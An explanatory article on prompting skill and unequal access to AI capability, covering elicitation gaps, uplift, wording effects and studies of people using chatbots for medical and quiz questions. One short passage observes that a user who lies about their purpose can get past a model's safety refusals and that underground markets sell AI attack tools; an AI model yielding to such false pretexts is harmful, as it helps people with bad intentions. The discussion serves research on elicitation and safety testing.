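# Prompting skill and unequal access to AI capability

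## Getting capability out of an AI model, and why users differ

Prompting skill is the ability to get useful work out of AI models through what one types, attaches, selects and asks next. These are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. People differ in this skill, so two people can get quite different help from the same model. Researchers first studied it as prompt engineering, and some now call it AI fluency. It affects who gains from AI and how much harm a person with bad intentions could do with it.

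In an invented example, Daniel and Ruth each own a café and pay for the same AI subscription. Profits at both cafés have fallen for six months while sales held steady.

Daniel types "Why is my café making less money?" without changing any settings. The model has no information about his café, so it lists causes that could apply to any café: rent, wages, waste, and prices that are too low. The last one sounds plausible to him, so he ends the chat and raises his prices.

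Ruth uploads a year of till records, supplier invoices and payroll. She picks the slower setting, in which the model reasons longer before answering, and switches on the tool that lets it run calculations. She mentions that she began opening on Sundays in March, and asks where the money went. The model replies that Sunday opening is the cause. Ruth reads the working and notices that the model counted part of her manager's salary as a Sunday cost, though she would pay that salary anyway. She points this out, and the model recalculates. Sundays now roughly break even, and most of the fall in profit comes from a dairy supplier who raised prices twice over the winter.

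The same analysis was available to Daniel. He paid for it and did not get it.

### Elicitation, and a way to measure what users miss

Elicitation means using requests, context, follow-up, tools and settings to get a model to show a capability it has. The word comes from safety testing, where a tester who asks badly may wrongly conclude that a model is harmless. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, such experiments guard against underestimating what skilled or malicious users could accomplish.

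The elicitation gap is the difference between the best performance known to be obtainable from a model on a task and the performance a given user obtains. Because the gap is measured against the best known performance, it grows for every user when someone discovers a better method, even though the users and the model have not changed.

Researchers often measure standalone performance instead, which is how well a model does when given the task without a human user. This is easier to test, but it is not the same as the best obtainable result. Ruth's correction improved on the model's own output. People can also make the result worse, as in an experiment on medical advice where accuracy fell from 94.9% for models alone to 34.5% for people using them.

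Published research also has an elicitation gap. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined thousands of academic papers that evaluate language models. Among full-text articles on models with a reasoning mode, only 21.2% disclosed whether that mode was on or off. When an article that doesn't disclose this reports that "AI" fails at some task, the failure may be due to a way of asking like Daniel's.

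A hypothetical example shows how the gap can change as models improve. Suppose the best known method solves 80 of 100 business problems with today's model, while Ruth solves 72 and Daniel solves 40. Now consider two possible successors to that model. One requests missing records before it answers. The other answers as readily as before, but produces far better analyses for users who connect it to their accounts.

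| Model | Best known result | Ruth | Daniel | Ruth's gap | Daniel's gap | Ruth's lead over Daniel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's model | 80 | 72 | 40 | 8 | 40 | 32 |
| Successor that asks for records | 90 | 84 | 70 | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| Successor that needs connecting | 95 | 90 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45 |

Both successors are better models, and Daniel does better with either. But one more than halves Ruth's lead and the other enlarges it.

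Daniel's elicitation gap differs from his uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than the same person, or a similar one, can do with other resources such as the internet. If Daniel could solve 35 of the problems with a search engine, his uplift is 5 problems today and 10 with the successor that needs connecting, so it doubles even though his elicitation gap widens. Researchers measure uplift with an uplift study, an experiment that compares people with and without AI access on the same tasks.

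### What the skill consists of

When people think of prompting skill, they usually think of wording. Strictly, wording skill is only the ability to phrase a single request well when it already contains all the needed information. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the request "Write a toast for Taylor" with one for a heartwarming five-minute toast to a best friend who is retiring and plays golf. The longer request should get the better toast, mainly because it contains facts that no rewording of the short one could supply. Similarly, *How to Ask the AI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of prompting for ordinary users, improves a question about the best time to visit Paris partly by adding that the traveller loves the off-season. Prompting advice often fails to distinguish wording a request well from supplying the information it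 needs.

Supplying the relevant facts is hard because people forget that the model lacks them. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) attributes this to the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to assume that others share one's context, and adds that today's models default to answering rather than asking. A model that asked good questions would relieve the user of some of this work. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), models built AI agents for a simulated business user who had a fixed set of requirements. Claude Opus 5 drew out 65% of them, more than any other model, while human builders drew out 83%. Builds also scored higher when more requirements were uncovered, though mostly because the stronger models were better at both.

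Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* counted behaviours in 9,830 conversations with Claude. Users followed up or refined their request in 85.7% of them, but stated their goal clearly before asking for help in only 51.1% and gave an example of a good result in only 41.1%. Conversations with follow-up were 5.6 times as likely to include a challenge to the model's reasoning. When the model produced documents, code or similar outputs, users gave more direction but evaluated less. These counts cover only what people typed, so they miss checks made elsewhere, such as running the code or looking up a figure.

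A person can be good at one of these things and bad at another. Nguyen, Babe and colleagues (2024) studied 120 beginning coders in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*. They treated three difficulties as separate: describing what the program should do, telling whether the generated code was right, and revising the prompt when the code was wrong.

Ruth caught the salary mistake because she understands a café's costs, not because she understands AI. Domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the task's subject, helps a user decide which facts to mention and notice when an answer is wrong. In this field, a novice is someone with little or no training in the subject, whatever their experience with AI, so a programmer who uses AI agents all day is still a novice in virology.

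The last component is choosing models, tools and reasoning effort. The AI Security Institute's list of elicitation techniques is mostly of this type:

- giving the model a command line or internet access
- generating several answers and keeping the best
- placing the model in a scaffold, a program that guides it through repeated steps
- having several copies of the model criticise one another

The AI Security Institute notes that elicitation can improve a model's capability as much as using five to twenty times as much training compute. Most of these techniques are unavailable to someone who only types into a chat window, but some are simple. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, recommends telling a model to "think hard", reporting more consistent results than when the model chose its own effort.

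Small losses in each component could combine into a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine aspects of a test's setup, including the model's tier, tools and reasoning mode. If each aspect retains 90% of the obtainable performance and the losses multiply, 39% remains; at 95% each, 63% remains. They acknowledge that real losses are not independent. A good follow-up can also make up for a vague first prompt, so these figures only illustrate the effect and don't estimate its actual size.

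Researchers who want a single measure of all this use collaborative ability, which is how well a person performs with an AI. They estimate it separately from how well the person performs alone, since Ruth may get better results with an AI simply because she is better at running a café.

### Barriers that are not skill

Daniel's trouble was skill. Plenty of people get less from AI for other reasons, and the remedies differ.

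Price is one barrier to getting capability out of an AI model. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by Willison (2026), says 90% or more of ChatGPT users do not pay. Evans sees OpenAI's move into advertising partly as a way to afford giving those users the most powerful models, so this barrier may shrink even if users don't get better at prompting.

Users also differ in what they have permission to do. Under verified access, a company gives approved users fewer restrictions or stronger models after checking who they are and why they want access. Clever phrasing is not supposed to substitute for that approval.

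The language a user writes in also affects how well a model performs, even among widely spoken languages. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' accuracy in English, French and Spanish on a test of following instructions. Qwen3-8b's accuracy differed by 31 percentage points between its best and worst languages, and that of Aya-expanse-32B, which Cohere markets for multilingual use, differed by about 26. Both are fairly small models, and the best current ones may do better, but such gaps are not the user's fault.

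Some people get little out of AI models because they have barely tried. This barrier is the hardest to tell apart from lack of skill, because usage data mix the two. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* reports that the typical power user uses seven times as many reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while it works through a problem, as the typical user. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, this compares users above the 95th percentile in usage with the median paying user, so part of the gap comes from how the groups are defined. The figure also cannot distinguish a person who does not know how to get a difficult analysis from one who wanted a recipe and got it. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* finds that some countries use three times as much of this reasoning per person as others, and that income alone does not explain the difference.

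To Evans, talk of a "capability gap" looks like a way to avoid admitting that the product does not yet meet a daily need. That seems a fair objection to reading OpenAI's ratio as a measure of skill. It is weaker against experiments that give everyone the same model, the same task and a reason to try, because differences in the results cannot come from price or lack of interest.

### From magic phrases to models that reason unasked

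Prompt engineering got much of its early reputation from one sentence, "Let's think step by step". Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, placed it at the start of a model's answer to a question. The model then wrote out its reasoning, and a second prompt extracted the final answer. With an OpenAI model of the time, this raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The sentence did not help on commonsense questions. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, later reviewed more than 100 papers on this technique, known as chain-of-thought prompting, and found strong benefits mainly in mathematics and logic.

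Still, a user who knew the phrase could get several times as many correct answers from the same model as one who did not. Most people were not good at discovering such things. In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) had people without AI expertise design prompts for a chatbot. The participants tried ideas opportunistically rather than testing them systematically. *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024) describes similar trouble among 16 people who used an AI assistant for help with software. Two of them broke the task into steps and got the output they wanted. Others treated the assistant like a search engine, and participants dismissed the written prompting guidelines as unnecessary.

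Standard prompting techniques can help some later models less, or even lower their scores. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Mathstral, a small model specialised in mathematics, on GSM8K. It scored 83.8% when given only the problem. Asking for step-by-step reasoning added 2.3 points, but with worked examples written by humans, long a standard technique, it scored at most 74.2%. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model of similar size, still gained 14 points from being asked to reason step by step.

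Newer models often reason in writing without being asked, and sometimes when told not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 36 models to give only the final answer. The most accurate of them, Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, still wrote long answers to 79% of a set of competition mathematics questions. Prompting it to reason step by step improved its accuracy by only 2.7 points. The researchers then began the answer for the model and cut it off after a few words, which left no room to reason. Step-by-step prompting improved on that baseline by 16.0 points. Written reasoning is as useful as ever, but users no longer have to know to ask for it. Three leading developers do not let users switch it off in their flagship models.

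So the model now does one part of what a skilled user had to do, because developers can train it to reason by default. It is less clear whether models will take over the rest, since some of it depends on information that developers cannot train on, such as Ruth's invoices.

### More capable, and less restricted?

The café example assumes that the same model does substantially more for skilled users. Experiments are needed to establish whether it does, how large the effect is, and which component produces it.

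Skilled users may also get less restricted AI. Training, filters and account rules are meant to stop models from helping with harmful requests. Much knowledge is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses, so these safeguards have to rely on clues about what the user wants. A nurse who asks which dose of a drug is lethal may get a needless refusal if she does not mention her work. She may get an answer if she knows to explain herself, but a person who is lying can give the same explanation.

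That makes prompting skill a matter of security as well as fairness, which is why researchers have tested what novices achieve with AI on dangerous tasks. Underground marketplaces now sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attack requires, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). An attacker who couldn't get that help from a model can therefore buy it from someone more skilled.

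## How much the wording of a request matters

Wording skill is fairly easy to test separately from the rest of prompting skill. A researcher takes a question that already contains all the needed facts, phrases it in several ways, and compares the quality of the answers.

### One medical question in five versions

Jin, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models*, ran this test on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical exam questions. They had GPT-5.5 rewrite each question in the styles of someone with low health and digital literacy, a typical adult, and a college graduate without medical training, and told it not to add, remove or alter any clinical fact. For a fourth style, "prompt engineer", they put instructions to reason systematically before the original question. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, then answered every version. The right-hand column below gives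 its accuracy after an automatic rewriter rephrased the questions.

| Version of the question | Accuracy | Accuracy after automatic rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Low literacy | 82.4% | 83.4% |
| Original | 82.6% | – |
| Everyday user | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| Educated user | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| Prompt engineer | 83.4% | 83.9% |

Accuracy rises slightly with the sophistication of the prompt. Of the ten possible pairs of prompt versions, only low literacy and prompt engineer differ significantly, by 1.0 point (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.9). This is weak evidence, because ten comparisons will fairly often produce a false positive even if phrasing has no effect. These two versions also differ in more than wording, since the prompt engineer version contains an extra instruction. Among the versions that differ only in phrasing, the widest gap is 0.5 points, which is too small for this experiment to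 distinguish from zero.

To sum up such results in one number, Jin and colleagues propose the Prompt Equity Score. It is one minus the standard deviation of the accuracies divided by their mean:

PES = 1 − σ / μ

The five accuracies before rewriting have a mean of 82.8. They differ from it by −0.4, −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.6 points. The squares of these differences average 0.116, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.116, or about 0.341. Dividing that by 82.8 gives 0.0041, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.9959.

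A score that close to 1 reflects a small gap here, but large gaps can also produce high scores. Five styles with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% would still score 0.82, and a model that performed equally badly for everyone would score a perfect 1. The gap in percentage points is easier to interpret.

The automatic rewriter is a language model that rephrases a request before the answering model receives it. In one case it turned "3 HIV medicines" into "three-drug antiretroviral regimen", and in another it organized a long, unstructured patient history under headings. Rewriting narrowed the gap between the low-literacy and prompt engineer versions from 1.0 point to 0.5, and afterwards no pair of versions differed significantly. Some of the improvement may have come from the standard reasoning guidance that the rewriter adds, rather than from better phrasing. *Prompt Adaptation as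 a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* covers automatic rewriting in image generation.

Jin and colleagues tested one small model on one benchmark, using synthetic users. GPT-5.5's imitation of a person with low literacy may not be very realistic. In particular, it still mentions every relevant symptom and test result. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) points out that real patients' questions are often short, open-ended and missing critical context. Including all the facts was the right choice for isolating the effect of wording, but it means the one-point gap does not estimate how much worse off patients with low literacy are overall.

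### Why older studies found much larger effects

A few years ago, researchers reported effects many times this size. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts that contained a few solved examples, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model of the time, changed by up to 76 percentage points. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it would work for another, so users could not just learn the best one. Paraphrasing also had large effects. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this research, an earlier study found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for the larger Llama-2-70B-chat.

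These figures compare the best version of a prompt with the worst, so they overstate what a typical user would lose. Some of the sensitivity also came from how researchers scored the answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, gave seven models the same questions in 12 templates. They first used a common scoring method that compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the researchers instead had another model judge whether each written answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point, because this method counted correct answers that the first had missed.

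Hua and colleagues also had people grade a sample of the answers. For 73% of the questions, the answers from the 12 templates were either all right or all wrong. Phrasing changed the outcome for about a quarter of the questions, but the changes mostly cancelled out in the average.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, found the same pattern with politeness. They put 198 PhD-level science questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, 100 times each, beginning either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". On individual questions, the choice shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by as much as 61 points in one direction and 63 in the other, but over the whole set the difference nearly vanished. Nobody could have known in advance which questions the wording would affect, so there was no skill for a user to learn.

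*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence that newer models are still sensitive to wording. The researchers altered multiple-choice questions without changing their meaning and recorded the worst result for each type of change, averaged over six benchmarks. The worst paraphrase lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered GPT-5's by 5.7. Typos, odd spacing and similar damage to words lowered their scores by 6.5 and 9.3 points, respectively.

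GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so these losses may be larger than a user would see with reasoning switched on. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, though, its average loss from typos, missing small words and extra spaces fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4. Garbled typing still seems to lower even strong models' scores by a few points, while rephrasing a clean question often lowers them very little. This puts people who type in a hurry or have trouble with spelling at a disadvantage, but correcting the errors takes little skill with a spellchecker.

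### Prompting tricks and reasoning models

Much prompting advice consists of stock additions to a request, such as telling the model to think step by step or to act as an expert. *ReasonLab* (2026) compared seven of these techniques on multiple-choice questions. Five improved accuracy, by 3.9 to 4.7 points, and none of these was reliably better than the others. One of the five was a single clause giving the model a role, while another had the model write three worked examples before answering. The two that failed, one of which just repeated the prompt, were the only two that did not ask the model to reason. The gains disappeared with models that reason by default.

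So these tricks probably worked by getting the model to reason, and their exact wording hardly mattered. Ariel and colleagues found more direct evidence of this when they tried six ways of asking for the final answer. Some led models to write out their reasoning more often than others, and accuracy rose with the amount of reasoning. When models had no room to reason, accuracy stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% whatever the wording.

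In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt simply asked for the answer, another cast the model as an instructor with a perfect score and prescribed a method for eliminating wrong options, and a third demanded a single letter. The choice of prompt made no significant difference to any model. The leading models scored about 97% to 99% with all three, which left little room for improvement. Two small models scored only around 57% and 63%, and the instructor prompt did not significantly help them either, though their results were too noisy to rule out a small effect. Switching off reasoning had a larger effect than changing the prompt for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, lowering their scores by 3.4 and 2.5 points.

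Emotional appeals in a prompt do little on average. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) reports that fixed emotional openings usually changed accuracy only slightly, and whether they helped or hurt depended on the task and the model. A program that learned to choose an emotion for each question produced more reliable gains, but a person could hardly do this by hand.

Some prompting techniques now make results worse. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that the worked examples in their experiment lowered scores by distracting the model. The model has to adapt to the examples' style and format, which helps only if the examples also provide useful information. With the most advanced reasoning model they tested, even model-written examples led to lower scores than no examples.

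*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) describes a similar decline for programming tasks. Adding examples to the prompt improved the results of two weaker models, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, by more than ten points on average, while GPT-4o gained little or did worse. The technique that still helped GPT-4o somewhat was one that added new information to the prompt. People who use small or old models can therefore still benefit from the standard tricks, but knowing them gives users of newer, larger models little advantage.

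### Why writing tasks may be different

Nearly all of these tests use questions with a right answer. Much of what people ask AI for is writing, where the phrasing of the request seems to matter more.

In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied the effect of non-native English. They had a model translate real writing requests from Chinese into English at proficiency levels from 1 to 4, applied separately to content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. At the lowest level, one request begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". 34 models, all with downloadable weights, answered a sample of 5,000 requests, and another model graded the answers on a five-point scale.

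Each one-level improvement in a single aspect of the request went with an answer graded 0.04 to 0.14 points higher on a five-point scale, compared with 0.21 points for a model ten times larger. The analysis left out a fifth aspect, organisation, because it overlapped too much with the other four. If the effects of those four simply add up, as the analysis assumes, a request at the top level in all of them would get an answer 0.8 to 1.4 points better than a request at the bottom level in all of them, which would be a large difference.

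The models did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but they did mirror the organisation and vocabulary of the request. A disorganised request therefore tended to get a less organised answer. People who use AI because they find it hard to write in English can thus get back text with some of the same problems. Zhou and colleagues tested this mirroring on only three fairly small models, so it may be weaker in the best current ones.

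Part of the effect on quality probably comes from missing information rather than wording. The instructions for the lowest content level called for vague or off-topic ideas, which removes information from the request as well as polish. Human raters gave the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, which suggests that most but not all of it survived. Among pairs of requests with similar meaning, better content, vocabulary and mechanics were still associated with better answers. Organisation made almost no difference to quality, and better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers. The grades are also rough, as they correlated only moderately (0.55) with those of human graders.

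Still, there are good reasons to expect writing tasks to be more sensitive to wording. In a multiple-choice question, the options limit the damage that clumsy phrasing can do. However awkwardly a patient describes a symptom, the model only has to choose from the listed diseases, and it answers with a letter rather than prose it could organise badly. When a user asks for an email, the phrasing also suggests what sort of email they want. A plain email in response to a plainly worded request may suit someone who wants to sound like themselves, but not someone who hoped to sound fluent.

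In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), telling a model to act as an expert, with a detailed description of the role, improved its answers in five of eight categories of open-ended task, including writing, but lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Such a role seems to help with style and presentation more than with recalling facts.

An open-ended answer can also get vaguer without becoming wrong, and a test of accuracy will not detect this. *MIRA* (2026), a test of medical answers in two languages, compares answers to technical and everyday phrasings of the same health question to find those that omit or weaken information the person needs. Jin and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which could not have revealed this problem.

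### How much of the gap wording explains

When a question has a right answer and the request already contains the facts, wording accounts for very little of the difference in results between users of current models. In the medical test, it accounted for half a point, or one point if the instruction to reason is included. In the law test, the effect was too small to detect. Garbled typing can lower scores by several points, especially when the model does little reasoning.

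By contrast, the loss was about 60 points in the medical advice experiment that compared models alone with people using them. The tasks differ, so one figure cannot be subtracted from the other, but phrasing seems unlikely to account for more than a small part of a loss that big. Even professional editing would not add the missing invoices to Daniel's question about his café.

Wording may explain a noticeable share of the gap in writing tasks. The size of that share is uncertain because the best evidence comes from machine-made imitations of non-native English and does not fully separate phrasing from content. That evidence also covers only the first answer. A user who gets a clumsy draft can ask for a better one, though Zhou and colleagues note that the extra turns are a burden that falls on less fluent users.

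## Skill in conversation with a model

Skill can matter more in a conversation than in a single request, because the user can add facts, ask follow-up questions and object to doubtful answers. The user can also go wrong in more ways, such as by leaving out facts the model needs or ignoring a correct answer.

### The medical-advice experiment

Both problems were large in the medical-advice experiment mentioned earlier. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK descriptions of a medical problem. They asked them which healthcare service they needed, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and which medical conditions were relevant to that choice.

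Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that fitted each scenario. The scenarios included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS (British health service) site. Each group produced 600 answers. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one condition on the doctors' list.

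When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The models alone chose the right service 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, a result not significantly different from the control group's.

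For naming conditions, then, the elicitation gap was at least 60 points, and uplift was negative. People did worse with a model that almost always had the answer than with a search engine. (Models alone have also outscored novices who use them in some biology tests.)

The scoring may exaggerate the gap, because participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model that lists several has more chances to match the doctors' list. This does not affect the results for choosing a service, where GPT-4o and Command R+ alone also did better than any group of people using AI.

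### Facts left out and suggestions ignored

To find out where the right answers disappeared, Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Participant named one at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
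| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations. So about 26 percentage points of the loss came from conversations where the model never mentioned one, and at least another 34 came from conversations where it did but the participant did not use it.

The researchers also read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Several participants mainly asked closed questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could suggest. A doctor would have interviewed the patient, because patients often don't know which symptoms are important.

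The models also made mistakes of their own. In two of the transcripts, a model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. In another case, two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, with equal skill and in very similar words. One was advised to lie down in a dark room, and the other to seek emergency care.

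Why participants ignored correct suggestions is less clear, but one reason is that these came mixed with wrong ones. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were on the list, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions. Without medical knowledge, they had little basis for choosing among the suggestions, and one explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Even so, some participants without expertise noticed a mistake and steered the conversation away from it.

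People caused only part of the loss. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, instructed to use everyday language and keep its messages fairly short. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far better than the human participants but still 34 percentage points below the models alone. Describing a case in lay terms over chat seems to lose a good deal of information even when a capable model plays the patient.

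The simulated patients also failed to predict which scenarios people would find difficult. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that use a model to imitate users, including Jin and colleagues' test of medical questions in five styles.

### Do newer models lose less?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. They expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether users would benefit. Several later studies have tested parts of the problem.

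*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 people who reported symptoms through the Fitbit app to one of five chatbots. One let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked for more information, using either standard medical questions or their own. Each chatbot produced a list of possible diagnoses, which the researchers compared with the diagnoses some users had received from clinicians. The four that asked for more information were 27.6% more accurate on average.

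All five chatbots ran on the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the difference came from who led the conversation. This is good evidence that missing facts cause a large part of the loss, and that a model can recover some of them by asking for them. But the study graded the chatbot's list, not the user's conclusion, so it cannot show whether people also got better at acting on correct suggestions. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also well behind current models.

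More recent models still tend to give advice before they have the facts. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 with scripted patients whose opening messages were vague. One patient wrote "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". None of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medication in its reply. The patient later disclosed having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection, a combination that can be an emergency.

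Across four such cases, 9 of 12 first replies gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. Eight of the 12 asked at least three useful questions, often alongside the advice, so a patient who read to the end and replied could still have got better help. With a short instruction to ask first, none of the 12 replies began with self-care advice, but only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication. In the simulated consultations of *AIPatient Arena* (2026), too, most models failed to ask about past medical history more often than about any other kind of information.

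These later tests are small, use simulated patients or leave out the user's final decision. They suggest that missing facts are still a problem, but they can't show how much of the 60-point gap would remain with today's best models.

### Measuring collaborative ability

The medical experiment shows how much people lose on average, but not whether some people reliably lose less than others, as they should if conversation with a model is a skill. To test that, researchers need to observe the same people on several tasks, both with and without AI.

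For *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) paid people in the US to answer multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, with a bonus of ten cents for each correct answer. Participants first answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed the results for 667 people and 396 questions.

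Their statistical model gives each person a solo ability for working without AI, written θ (theta), and a collaborative ability, written κ (kappa). Each question also has a difficulty for people working alone, β, and an adjustment, γ, for how much harder or easier it is with AI. The probability of a correct answer is then:

Alone: P(correct) = logistic(θ − β)

With AI: P(correct) = logistic(κ − (β + γ))

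The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 73% and −1 into 27%. When ability equals difficulty, the person has an even chance.

Suppose Ruth and Daniel both have a solo ability of 0.5, and a question has a difficulty of 0.5. Alone, each has a 50% chance of getting it right. AI lowers the question's difficulty by 0.5 (γ = −0.5), so the difficulty with AI is 0. If Ruth's collaborative ability is 1.5 and Daniel's is 0.5, her chance with AI is 82% and his is 62%. A test taken without AI would not reveal this difference.

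The two abilities can be estimated separately because different people answered the same questions alone and with AI, which shows how hard each question is in each condition. Ruth's solo answers determine her estimated θ. Her estimated κ rises if she does better with AI than other AI users do on the same questions.

Three solo questions are too few to measure a person's ability well, since one lucky guess could change the result a lot. The statistical model allows for this by pulling uncertain estimates towards the average. Riedl and Weidmann therefore make claims only about how much people differ overall and how closely the two abilities are related, not about individuals.

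Riedl and Weidmann found evidence that people have separate abilities for working alone and working with AI, rather than one general ability they use for both. They compared a one-ability and a two-ability version of their model by testing how well each predicted answers not used to fit them. The two-ability version predicted better, by about five standard errors.

### How separate the two abilities are

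Some participants answered six questions alone instead of three, which gives a better measure of solo ability. Among them, solo and collaborative ability had a correlation of 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.79. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance in collaborative ability that solo ability predicts. The unpredicted share is 59% at the central estimate and at least 38% across the interval.

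In the full sample, the correlation was only 0.34, which would leave 88% of the variance unexplained. The estimate from people with six solo questions is probably more reliable.

Some of this unexplained variance may not be specific to AI. The participants with six solo questions answered them in two rounds, and their solo abilities in the two rounds correlated at 0.82. By the same arithmetic, about a third of the variance in solo ability in one round could not be predicted from the other, even though nobody used AI in either. People may have been more tired or more careful in one round. The central estimate of 59% is well above a third, so collaborative ability does seem partly separate, but perhaps less so than the figures first suggest. The uncertainty ranges of the two correlations also overlap.

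Working alone, people answered 55.5% of questions correctly. After adjusting for question difficulty and individual ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy by 16 percentage points and GPT-4o by 24. People with low solo ability gained most. The finding that AI narrowed the skill gap by about 59% is based on the variance in ability, which fell from 1.39 when people worked alone to 0.58 with AI. Because variance is in squared units, the standard deviation is closer to what people usually mean by a gap, and it fell by about 35%. Part of the narrowing occurred because the best participants had little room to improve on multiple-choice questions. Field experiments on productivity are a better guide to what happens at work.

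Solo ability helped about half as much when people worked with AI. An amount that added 1 to the log-odds of a correct answer when people worked alone added only 0.46 when they worked with AI. Collaborative ability helped more on questions that the AI tended to get right. This suggests that good collaborators do well largely by drawing out what the model can already do, and less by correcting its mistakes.

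In this dataset, the skill may be fairly mundane. Chang and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, so participants had to retype the question or put it in their own words. They looked at conversations in which participants got a question wrong with GPT-4o's help, even though GPT-4o always got it right on its own. In 69% of these conversations, the participant's opening message was not a near-exact version of the question. Often it was a related but ambiguous question, such as a mathematics problem missing crucial information. Riedl and Weidmann likewise found that the further a prompt departed from the original text, the worse the AI's response tended to be.

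Someone who retyped every question would probably have scored well, so the statistical model's estimate of collaborative ability may partly reflect willingness to type. Chang and colleagues had a good reason to disable pasting, though, because people outside an experiment usually have their question in their heads and have nothing to paste.

### Inferring what the AI knows

Riedl and Weidmann suggest that theory of mind, the capacity to reason about what someone else knows, believes and intends, helps explain why some people collaborate better. With AI, this means working out what information the model has and what it can do. Someone who forgets that the model can't see their invoices, for example, has misjudged what information it has.

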